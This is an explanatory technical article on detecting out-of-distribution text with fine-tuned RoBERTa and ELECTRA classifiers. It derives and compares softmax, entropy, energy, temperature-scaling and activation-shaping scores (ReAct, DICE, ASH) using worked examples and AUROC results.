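# Detecting out-of-distribution text with fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA classifiers: building uncertainty scores and comparing them by AUROC

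## What an out-of-distribution score has to do

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source, topic or task than a trained classifier's training examples. A text classifier is usually built by taking a pretrained transformer, a neural network already trained on a large body of unlabelled writing, and training it further on labelled examples of one task. The classifier assigns every text it receives to one of a fixed list of classes. An out-of-distribution score is a number that accompanies this prediction and should be higher when the text is unlike the training data.

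Suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Someone then pastes in the abstract of a patent for a hydraulic valve. The abstract expresses no opinion, but the classifier's two output probabilities must sum to one, and it may well return "positive" with a probability of 0.98, just as it might for a glowing review. An out-of-distribution score has to distinguish the abstract from the review. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) addresses document-processing systems in which a text like the abstract should go to a human reviewer before the wrong label reaches later stages of the pipeline.

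### From a text to a probability

The pretrained models RoBERTa-base and ELECTRA-base have nearly the same dimensions. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both on eight classification tasks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*. They report that each has 12 layers and a representation size of 768, with 125 million parameters in RoBERTa and 110 million in ELECTRA.

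A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces built up from bytes, so the tokeniser can encode any string without an "unknown" token. A chemical name in a patent breaks into more pieces than a common word would, but the tokeniser still accepts it.

Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and each of the 12 layers updates every vector with information from the other tokens. The tokeniser puts a special marker at the front of every input. After the last layer, the marker's vector represents the whole text, and the classification head turns it into one number per class.

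Several out-of-distribution scores use the penultimate activations, the vector that enters the classifier's final linear layer, so they depend on how the classification head is built. The documentation for the RoBERTa classifier in Hugging Face's Transformers library describes the head as a linear layer, but the code has two. A user quotes the code in the forum thread *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?* The first-token vector passes through a dense layer from 768 numbers to 768, then through the tanh function, which maps every value to between −1 and 1, and then through the output layer. With this head, the penultimate activations are the tanh outputs, not the vector that leaves layer 12. The RoBERTa paper does not describe the extra layer, and the same user found one in several other heads in the library. The ELECTRA paper describes a simple linear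 classifier on top of the network, but an implementation may differ, so anyone computing such a score should check the code of the head they use.

The numbers that leave the head are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: for logits z₁ to z_C,

p(class c | text) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)).

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives the predicted class a probability of 50%, a gap of 3 gives 95.3% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, so even a modest gap produces a probability close to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the overconfidence of neural classifiers to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, the predicted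 digit had an average probability of 91%.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

To pretrain RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in a passage, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the network to predict the originals. This method comes from BERT, an earlier transformer, but they trained for longer and used over 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB. They also selected a new set of tokens each time a passage was repeated, and dropped BERT's additional task of predicting whether two segments belong together.

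ELECTRA is pretrained to spot replaced words. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) train a small generator network to fill gaps in a text with plausible words, then pass the altered text to a second network, which labels every token as original or replaced. If "the pilot landed the plane" becomes "the pilot boarded the plane", the second network should label "boarded" as replaced. If the generator happens to produce the original word, that token counts as original. The second network learns from all the tokens, whereas RoBERTa's loss covers only the selected 15%. The generator is discarded after pretraining, and the second network is what people download as ELECTRA. The base-size model has two versions, one pretrained on 3.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, the other for much longer on a corpus about ten times as large.

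ELECTRA's pretraining gives little reason to expect it to be naturally good at detecting out-of-distribution text. The model learns to spot single words that don't fit their context, and a well-written patent abstract has no such words, even if the abstract is out-of-distribution.

Fine-tuning adds a new head with random weights and adjusts the whole network on the labelled examples. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and did this five times per task with different random seeds. Using a set of Amazon reviews, they also measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer's representations of the training texts. The representations changed much more in the upper layers than in the lower ones, and in ELECTRA they changed most in the last layer. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that lower layers encode word forms and syntax, which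 most tasks can share, while upper layers encode task-specific information.

The training loss depends only on how well the classifier labels the training texts. Training adjusts the weights that determine the patent abstract's representation, but the loss doesn't constrain that representation. The head still assigns the abstract a label, as it would for any other text.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the threshold

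In-distribution (ID) text comes from the same source and task as the training data, which for the SST-2 classifier means sentences from film reviews. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text comes from a different source, topic or task. Because this definition is very broad, each experiment uses a specific dataset to represent OOD text.

Whether a classifier should reject an out-of-distribution (OOD) text depends on how the text differs from the training data. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and tested it on IMDb, a collection of full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. It classified 92.8% of the IMDb reviews correctly, against 95.6% on SST-2. IMDb is OOD by source, but a system that sent every IMDb review to a human would discard mostly correct predictions. A patent abstract has no correct sentiment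 label, so rejecting it loses no correct prediction. Researchers call a change of source or style with the same classes a background shift, and a change in the classes or topics a semantic shift.

Jelenić and colleagues say that a score U(x) should have a threshold ε such that U(x) < ε for almost every text from the ID distribution and U(x) > ε for almost every text from any sufficiently different distribution. They add that no real score separates ID from OOD texts perfectly. Where the two groups' scores overlap, raising ε reduces false alarms but misses more OOD texts.

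Researchers therefore usually compare scores without fixing ε and report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text scores higher than a randomly chosen ID text. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score need not be a probability or have any particular scale.

A score can rank texts in the wrong order if the classifier is confident on an out-of-distribution text, as with the 0.98 on the patent abstract, or unsure about an ID text that is hard to classify. For example, a film review that praises the acting but criticizes the script may leave the classifier near 50%, even though the review is ID. A score that measures only how undecided the classifier is will rank that review as more out-of-distribution than the patent abstract.

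### How many runs, and how much access

A single-pass score comes from one deterministic run of one trained model. Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, is off, so the same text always gets the same score.

Some older methods need more than one forward pass. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on, runs the text many times and computes the uncertainty of the combined prediction; Jelenić and colleagues used 30 runs per text. An ensemble combines several separately trained models. Their experiments used five, which requires fine-tuning five models and keeping them all in memory. Some single-pass scores also take extra computation because they need derivatives. BLOOD, the score that Jelenić and colleagues introduced, measures how sharply a layer's output changes when the previous layer's representation is perturbed, and they estimated it with 50 pairs of random vectors for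 each layer.

Access is a separate constraint, and the same paper sorts methods by it:

- Black-box methods need only the model's outputs. The plainest example is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class.
- White-box methods need the weights and the architecture. BLOOD belongs here, and so does Monte Carlo dropout, since someone must be able to switch the dropout on.
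- Open-box methods need training data, control over the training, or separate validation data. Ensembles are open-box, and so is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's representation lies from the nearest class mean of the training texts.

This division is useful in practice because model libraries offer many fine-tuned classifiers with little detail about their training. Someone who downloads one can compute a white-box score but not an open-box one. Much of the literature compares the two kinds of score as equals, which hides this difference.

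A score that takes fewer passes through the model does not necessarily need less access to data. The Mahalanobis distance takes a single pass but needs the training set, while Monte Carlo dropout takes 30 passes and needs no data. Methods that work on an already trained model, commonly called "post-hoc", can also need data. Baran and colleagues chose eight post-hoc methods because they fit easily into existing systems, and five of them need statistics from training or validation data.

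### The softmax baseline and its first test on transformers

Negative MSP was also the field's starting point. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 conference paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate a detector by repurposing existing datasets. The survey still called their baseline hard to beat five years after the paper first circulated.

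Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax probability is misleading as a measure of confidence, as the noise images show, but ranks inputs fairly well, because OOD inputs tend to get somewhat lower values than ID inputs. They tested this on images, text and speech, and reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. The text classifiers were small, pre-transformer networks. One that averaged word vectors, trained on IMDb reviews, reached an AUROC of 95% when the OOD inputs were customer reviews of products and 94% when they were snippets by professional film critics. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics reached only 75% when the OOD inputs came from five topics left out of training.

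Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 whether pretrained transformers do better. They trained a range of models on SST-2, used negative MSP as the score, and took the SST-2 test set as ID text. The OOD texts came from five other datasets, none of them used in training: posts from 20 Newsgroups, image captions from Multi30K, the English side of the WMT16 translation data, and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI, two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives AUROC in per cent for five of their eleven models. The LSTM and the ConvNet are older types of neural network that use pretrained word vectors (word2vec and GloVe). FAR95, in the last row, is the share of ID texts wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD texts, so lower is better.

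| OOD texts | Bag of words | LSTM (word2vec) | ConvNet (GloVe) | BERT Base | RoBERTa (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 17 | 44 | 64 | 83 | 90 |
| Multi30K | 77 | 55 | 73 | 93 | 89 |
| RTE | 63 | 36 | 77 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 56 | 53 | 74 | 92 | 92 |
| WMT16 | 58 | 58 | 74 | 85 | 83 |
| Mean AUROC | 54.2 | 49.3 | 72.5 | 88.1 | 88.7 |
| Mean FAR95 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 63.1 | 33.0 | 43.0 |

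Even the weakest pretrained transformer, a compressed version of BERT, averaged an AUROC of 83.1%, compared with 72.5% for the best model without transformer pretraining. The 17% for the bag-of-words model, whose only input is which words occur, is far below chance. In roughly five pairs out of six, that model was more confident about the newsgroup post than about the film review.

Older text models do not always fail at the task. The word-averaging classifier of 2016 scored above 90% AUROC on IMDb, while similar classifiers on SST-2 averaged 51.8% with word2vec vectors and 64.5% with GloVe vectors. The two experiments used different training sets, word vectors and OOD texts, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap, but the results show that AUROC depends on the whole set-up and not just on the type of model.

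RoBERTa has the highest mean AUROC of all eleven models, but its mean FAR95 is ten points worse than BERT Base's. Most of the gap comes from Multi30K, where RoBERTa raises false alarms on 61% of the film reviews and BERT Base on 22%, and from WMT16, where the rates are 65% and 48%. Apparently RoBERTa assigns very high confidence to a minority of the captions and translation sentences, and a threshold strict enough to catch them also flags most of the reviews. AUROC averages over all pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples, so this minority barely lowers it.

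It is less clear why pretraining helps. Higher accuracy is not a sufficient explanation, since earlier work on images found that more accurate classifiers are not reliably better detectors. The amount of text does not explain it either, because BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens and GloVe on about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data and self-supervised training both contribute, but they leave the question open. Their experiment used one training set for detection, tested RoBERTa only in its large size, and did not include ELECTRA. It also compared models using a single score, negative MSP, so it does not show whether another score would work better on the same transformer.

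## Computing scores from the classifier's outputs

The scores that take the least compute use only the classification head's outputs. In the formulas below, z₁ to z_C are a text's logits and p₁ to p_C are its softmax probabilities. Logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats. Each score is signed so that a higher value means "more likely OOD".

| Score | Formula | Assumption about OOD text |
|---|---|---|
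| Negative MSP | −max p_c | The predicted class gets less probability than it does for ID text |
| Entropy | −Σ p_c log p_c | The probability spreads over more classes |
| Negative maximum logit | −max z_c | No class gets a high logit |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_c) | The logits are low overall, especially the largest |
| Temperature-scaled MSP | −max exp(z_c/T) / Σ exp(z_k/T) | As for MSP, once a constant T has corrected the classifier's overconfidence |

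All five are single-pass scores, and only the last needs extra data, because T comes from a labelled validation set.

Suppose a three-class classifier returns the logits (4, 1, 0) for one text. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32. The MSP is 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.936, the entropy is 0.274 and the energy is −log 58.32 = −4.07. A second text gets the logits (2, −1, −2), each lower by 2. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so MSP and entropy are the same for both texts. But the second text's energy is −2.07 and its maximum logit is 2, so both of these scores rank it as more out-of-distribution than the first.

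The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so the energy score cannot be computed from probabilities alone. Using log-probabilities in place of the logits gives −log 1 = 0 for every text. Jelenić and colleagues count energy among the black-box scores, which is right only if the model's outputs include the logits.

Computing energy in 16-bit floating point can cause overflow. The largest number in this format is 65,504, so exp(z) overflows once a logit z exceeds 11.1. The usual remedy, given in the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), is to subtract a constant from every logit before taking exponentials and add it back after the logarithm. If the constant is the largest logit, no exponential exceeds 1.

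### Two classes: one ranking for MSP and entropy

For a two-class task such as SST-2, MSP and entropy always produce the same ranking. Let g ≥ 0 be the gap between the larger and the smaller logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the larger exponential gives

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

As g grows, exp(−g) shrinks, so MSP rises strictly with g. Now write p for the MSP. The entropy is

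H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

and its derivative is

dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −g.

The derivative is negative whenever g > 0, so entropy strictly decreases as p rises, and therefore as g rises. Negative MSP also strictly decreases as g rises. Under both scores, then, a text with a smaller gap scores higher, and texts with equal gaps tie. AUROC depends only on order and ties, so the two scores have the same AUROC on any test set.

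Dividing both logits by a positive temperature T does not change the AUROC here, because it turns the gap g into g/T and keeps all the gaps in the same order.

Rounding can break the equality slightly. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the softmax returns exactly 1 for any gap above about 17. Rounding stored probabilities to four decimals is much worse, because all texts with a gap above 9.9 then tie at 1. Ranking by the gap itself avoids both problems.

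On a two-class task, MSP, entropy and temperature-scaled MSP should have the same AUROC in every training run, and therefore the same average across runs. Readers can use this to check a published table. If the values differ by more than rounding error, the scores probably came from different models or test texts, or the code has a bug.

### More than two classes

With five classes, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. MSP doesn't depend on how the remaining 40% is divided among the other classes, whereas entropy is higher when it is spread evenly. The zeros stand for negligible probabilities, since a softmax never returns exactly 0.

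The two scores can also rank texts in opposite orders. The probabilities (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) have a lower MSP than (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so they look more out-of-distribution by MSP. They look less out-of-distribution by entropy, because their entropy is 0.69 compared with 1.23. Entropy works better if OOD texts spread their probability across many classes while difficult ID texts split it between two.

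In practice, the difference between MSP and entropy may be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, and its AUROCs correlated highly with those of MSP. That divergence equals log C minus the entropy, so it ranks texts in the reverse order of entropy.

Temperature can now change the ranking as well. Take the logits (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, −10, −10, −10). At T = 1 their MSPs are 0.834 and 0.818, but at T = 2 they are 0.528 and 0.675, so the order flips. To see why, let d_c be the distance of class c below the top logit. Then

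MSP = 1 / Σ exp(−d_c/T).

At a very low temperature T, the confidence ranking depends on the gap between the top two logits, because the second-highest logit dominates the sum over the other classes. At a very high T, every class counts, and the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit. A text with one logit close to the top and three far below it therefore moves up in the ranking as T rises.

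The maximum logit most clearly outperforms MSP when a classifier has many similar classes. 20 Newsgroups, for example, has separate groups for PC hardware and Mac hardware. A post about sharing a printer between a PC and a Mac might get a logit of 8 for both groups and 0 for the other eighteen. Its MSP is just under 0.5, which suggests it is out-of-distribution, but its maximum logit is as high as for a post that plainly belongs to one group. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in images in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. On a classifier with 365 kinds of scene, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On a ten-class benchmark, the gain was 0.14 points. Most text classification tasks have few classes, so they are more like the ten-class case.

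*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) interprets the maximum logit as a measure of how many attributes of the ID classes an input contains. The argument depends on outliers having fewer of these attributes, which is plausible for house numbers shown to an animal classifier but less safe to assume for text. For example, a patent abstract that describes a "superior" valve with "excellent" sealing contains words that a sentiment classifier associates with praise.

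### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling was originally a way to calibrate a classifier, which means making its probabilities match its accuracy: of the texts to which it assigns 80% confidence, about 80% should have the right label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, fit T in four steps:

1. Set aside labelled ID texts that the classifier did not train on.
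2. Run the trained classifier on them once and store the logits.
3. Find the T > 0 that minimises the average of −log p(true class) after dividing all logits by T.
4. Divide the logits of every new text by this T before the softmax.

If T is above 1, the probabilities become more even, and each approaches 1/C as T grows without limit. As T approaches 0, the top class's probability approaches 1. Changing T never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

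Fitting the temperature T is quick because it is the only parameter. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a unique minimum if the classifier gets at least one validation text wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fitted classifier becomes as overconfident as possible. This can happen when the validation set is small and easy. They suggest requiring T ≥ 1 as one solution, so that scaling never raises confidence.

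Log-probabilities can replace the logits in temperature scaling, since both give the same scaled probabilities. Someone who has only a classifier's probabilities can therefore fit a temperature if they have labelled texts.

Guo and colleagues measured calibration error as the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For their text classifiers, which predate transformers, temperature scaling reduced this error from 6.63% to 1.84% on the two-class SST data and from 8.02% to 4.11% on 20 Newsgroups. On Reuters news stories, the error rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%, but that classifier was already well calibrated.

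Temperature scaling fits T on in-distribution validation texts and assumes that the test texts come from the same distribution. A T fitted on film reviews therefore corrects the confidence on more film reviews, but may not help with patent abstracts. With several classes, scaling can improve or worsen the ranking. It can't change AUROC when there are only two classes, so the labelled validation set is unnecessary in that case if ranking is the only goal.

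### The argument for energy

The case for energy comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a different team from the one that built RoBERTa. They wanted a score that tracks how common an input is under the training distribution. An energy-based model assigns each input x a number E(x), and turns it into a probability density by

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

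where Z is a constant that makes the density sum to one over all possible inputs. Low energy means high density.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) argues that an ordinary classifier already contains such a model. The paper treats exp(z_y)/Z as the joint density of the input x and the class y. Summing over the classes gives p(x) = Σ exp(z_c)/Z, so E(x) is the energy score in the table. Dividing the joint density by p(x) gives back the softmax, so the classifier's predictions are unchanged. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) applies the same derivation to a text encoder. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and Z is the same for every text, ranking texts from lowest to highest energy ranks them from highest to lowest density.

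Liu and colleagues then compare energy with MSP. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log MSP = max z_c + E(x).

For the logits (4, 1, 0), log MSP is 4 − 4.066 = −0.066, so MSP is 0.936. ID inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel, and Liu and colleagues conclude that MSP is a biased score. *ETran* (2023) substitutes the density into the same equation and gets log MSP = −log p(x) + max z_c − log Z. If the maximum logit stayed constant, inputs with a higher density would have a lower MSP.

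Entropy has a similar decomposition, which *E-LANG* (2022) uses in a method for routing texts between a large and a small language model. Entropy equals −E(x) minus the average of the logits weighted by their predicted probabilities, so it also subtracts a measure of the logits' level. For logits (4, 1, 0), it is 4.066 − 3.792 = 0.274.

The decomposition of log MSP also shows that negative energy is close to the maximum logit. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a lemma that expresses negative energy as the maximum logit plus a non-negative term from the other logits. That term is −log MSP, which is 0.07 when MSP is 0.936 and at most log C, or 0.69 for two classes. When the classifier is confident, the two scores are nearly the same, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

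Liu and colleagues illustrate their point with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 photo gets an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photo of a house number gets an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. MSP already ranks this pair correctly, so the wider separation in energy adds nothing to AUROC. Their averages over six OOD sets are consistent with this. When the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images, energy wrongly accepts 33% of the OOD images and MSP 51%, yet the AUROCs are 91.9% for energy and 90.9% for MSP. MSP has the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

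### The offset that training leaves free

The density argument is incomplete because the density above is defined from the logits, and ordinary training never fits it to the frequency of the inputs. Marín (2026) explains in *ZeroPoint* that any number c(x), which can differ from text to text, can be added to all of a text's logits without changing the probabilities, the training loss or its gradients. The energy, however, changes by −c(x).

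A sentiment classifier could add 10 to both logits of every patent abstract and nothing to those of any film review. Its predictions would stay the same, but the energy of every abstract would drop by 10, and the abstracts could rank as the most in-distribution texts. Cross-entropy training minimises −log p(true class), which does not penalise this shift. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) gives short proofs that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged and can move the energy without limit.

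*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* also points out this extra degree of freedom and uses it to define the density. Training a model on that density encourages a good offset, but training a classifier only on labels does not. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) nevertheless describes energy as "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs. The formula proves that energy is aligned with the density that the logits define, which may be quite different from the density of real text.

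Liu and colleagues expect training to lower the energy of ID inputs overall, because cross-entropy raises the true class's logit and lowers the others, and the largest logit dominates the energy. This is plausible, but the common offset does not contribute to the decrease. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is p_c, or p_c − 1 for the true class, and these derivatives sum to zero. A gradient step taken directly on the logits therefore leaves their average unchanged, and the energy falls because the logits move apart. For example, (0, 0, 0) has an energy of −1.10 and (4, −2, −2) has an energy of −4.00, though both average zero.

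With two classes, we can isolate the part that energy adds to MSP:

−E(x) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + log(exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2)).

The second term rises with the gap g, so by itself it would rank texts exactly as MSP does. Any difference in ranking comes from the average logit, which the loss does not constrain. The output layer computes each logit from the penultimate activations with a weight vector, w₁ or w₂, and the gradients for these two vectors are always equal and opposite. Under the usual optimisers, w₁ + w₂ therefore keeps its random starting value, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay. The average logit is then the dot product of the activations and an essentially random vector, plus a constant. It may still separate ID from OOD text because their activations differ, but training does not optimise it for this.

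Energy can still work. Marín concludes that its success depends on regularities that training happens to produce, and whether a fine-tuned RoBERTa has them is an empirical question. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) describes many existing scores as heuristics without a rigorous likelihood interpretation. Li also co-authored the original energy paper. Their alternative scales every representation to length 1 and needs special training so that each class forms a cluster around a mean direction on the sphere. If the clusters follow the assumed distribution and the classes are equally common, a log-sum-exp score equals the log density of the representation, not of the text, up to scaling and a constant.

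*TriScore* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Some classes get higher logits than others whatever the input, so the raw energy also depends on which class the classifier predicts. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on ID calibration data before computing the energy. This removes fixed differences between classes, but not an offset that varies from text to text, and it requires calibration data, which the raw energy does not.

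Even a correct density might not be enough to detect OOD inputs reliably. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which densities from deep generative models proved unreliable for OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that density estimation and generative models also have fundamental limitations.

### Ambiguous text and unfamiliar text

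The mixed film review and the patent abstract may both get probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), although both labels fit the review equally well and neither fits the abstract.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A million more film reviews would not make the mixed review clearly positive, but a few thousand labelled patents would teach a classifier how to label the abstract. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that epistemic uncertainty can also come from using a type of model that cannot represent the true relationship between inputs and labels.

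OOD detection needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of a single softmax output mixes it with aleatoric uncertainty. In *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) show that entropy-based detectors misclassify ambiguous ID inputs as OOD, and that the curated datasets common in benchmarks hide this error because they contain few ambiguous examples. To expose it, they made Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many ambiguous ones. They also found the entropy of a single deterministic model unreliable on OOD inputs in particular, and advise against using it for OOD detection.

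SST-2 hides the problem in the same way because it excludes neutral sentences. A score that performs well on SST-2 may do worse on unfiltered reviews, many of which are lukewarm. Better calibration would not help, since a well-calibrated classifier *should* give the mixed review a probability near 50%.

Several models together can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose four separately trained classifiers all return (0.5, 0.5) for the review, while for the abstract two return (0.99, 0.01) and two return (0.01, 0.99). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69. The individual predictions for the abstract each have an entropy of 0.06. The difference of 0.64, called the mutual information, measures how much the classifiers disagree. For the review it is 0. A single-pass score cannot compute the mutual information because it has only one prediction. The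 supplement to the later conference version, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), surveys recent papers and finds that many use softmax confidence or entropy without addressing the confusion, while only two examine mutual information with ensembles.

Energy and the maximum logit sometimes avoid confusing ambiguous text with out-of-distribution text. A text with strong evidence for two classes might get the logits (4, 4, 0). Its MSP is about 0.50, against 0.96 for (4, 0, 0), but its energy is lower, at −4.70 against −4.04, so energy ranks the ambiguous text as more in-distribution. This requires a classifier that raises the logits of both fitting classes together, as in the example of the printer post. Training a two-class sentiment classifier does little to encourage this. If the average logit stays near zero, the mixed review gets logits near (0, 0), and energy ranks it as out-of-distribution,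 as MSP and entropy do.

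## Computing scores from activations, gradients and layer-to-layer changes

In a two-class RoBERTa-base classifier, the output layer reduces 768 penultimate activations to two logits, which can hide an unusual pattern among the activations. ReAct, DICE and ASH change the activations or the output weights before computing energy. Gradient scores measure how much a text would change the classifier's weights if it were a training example. BLOOD measures how sharply a layer's output responds to small changes in its input.

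### Editing activations before computing energy

ReAct, DICE and ASH all began with image classifiers. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, recorded the penultimate activations of ResNet-50, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For ID photos, the average activation was nearly the same from unit to unit. For OOD photos, the averages varied widely and a few units had very high ones. High activations can raise the logits and make an OOD photo look familiar, so ReAct caps them:

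1. Run ID data through the classifier, pool the penultimate activations and take a high percentile, usually the 90th, as the cap a.
2. For a new input, replace every activation h_i by min(h_i, a).
3. Compute the logits from the capped activations with the original output layer.
4. Compute the energy of these logits.

In ResNet-50, the 90th percentile of the activations was 1.00 and the 99th was 2.25. A cap at the 90th percentile raised the mean AUROC from 86% to 93%, while a cap at the 65th lowered it to 74%. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using random-noise images as a stand-in for OOD data. The cap also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, but a system can avoid this by predicting from the original activations and using the capped ones only for the score.

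Sun and colleagues explain why the cap helps by modeling the activations as normally distributed values with the negative ones set to zero. Under this model, the cap lowers the average activation more for OOD inputs if their activations vary more and have a longer tail of high values. The effect on the logits depends on the output weights. The cap lowers the logit of class c by Σ w_ci · max(h_i − a, 0), where w_ci is the weight from unit i to class c. The logit rises if negative weights on the capped units make this sum negative.

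Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, edit the weights instead. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that only some of the units contributed to the "airplane" logit when the photo showed an airplane. OOD photos activated many other units by varying amounts, and these contributions made the logit more variable. DICE removes the weights that matter least for ID data:

1. For every unit i and class c, average the contribution w_ci · h_i over ID data.
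2. Keep the k weights with the largest average contributions and set the rest to zero.
3. Compute the logits with the remaining weights and the original biases, then the energy.

A two-class RoBERTa classifier has 1,536 output weights, so dropping 90% of them leaves 154. "Largest" means most positive here, so the first weights dropped are those that lower a logit on average. On CIFAR-100, dropping just the first 10% clearly improved detection, which Sun and Li attribute to the high variance of these weights' contributions on OOD inputs. Detection began to worsen when 99% of the weights were dropped.

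ReAct and DICE both need ID data, for the cap and for the average contributions. ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, needs none, because it takes its threshold from each input's own activations. The version called ASH-S works as follows:

1. Add up the input's activations to get s1.
2. Set the smallest ones, often 90% of them, to zero.
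3. Add up the remaining activations to get s2.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by exp(s1/s2), pass them to the output layer and compute the energy.

If ASH-S prunes half of the activations (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), their sum falls from 4 to 3. It then multiplies the remaining activations by exp(4/3) = 3.79, which gives (7.59, 3.79, 0, 0). ASH-P is a simpler version that skips the rescaling, which gives (2, 1, 0, 0). ASH-B, also simpler, sets each remaining activation to the original sum divided by the number that remain, which gives (2, 2, 0, 0). On ImageNet, all three improved on plain energy, ASH-B and ASH-S by much more than ASH-P.

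If no activation is negative, s2 cannot exceed s1, so the factor is at least e, or 2.72. It grows quickly as the activations spread over more units. If the remaining tenth of the units holds half of the total, the factor is exp(2) = 7.4, and if it holds a quarter, the factor is exp(4) = 54.6. It's not obvious why ID inputs should have more widely spread activations than OOD inputs, and Sun and Li's finding that OOD photos activate many extra units might suggest the reverse. Djurisic and colleagues argue that large networks produce far richer representations than the task requires, so most of a representation can be removed with little loss. This explains why pruning does little harm to accuracy, but not why the rescaling separates ID from OOD inputs. The evidence for ASH-S comes mainly from its results with image networks.

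### What goes wrong with signed activations

The image networks apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and Sun and colleagues' model of the activations assumes this. The tanh in the Transformers library's RoBERTa head returns both positive and negative values, and an activation of −0.8 is as strong a signal as one of 0.8.

Suppose a tanh head produces (0.9, 0.1, −0.8, −0.3), and ASH-S prunes half. It removes the two lowest values, −0.8 and −0.3, and keeps 0.1, even though −0.8 is the second-strongest signal. The sum is −0.1 before pruning and 1.0 after it, so ASH-S multiplies the remaining values by exp(−0.1/1.0) = 0.90. This shrinks them to 0.81 and 0.09, whereas the same step always enlarges the remaining activations in an image network.

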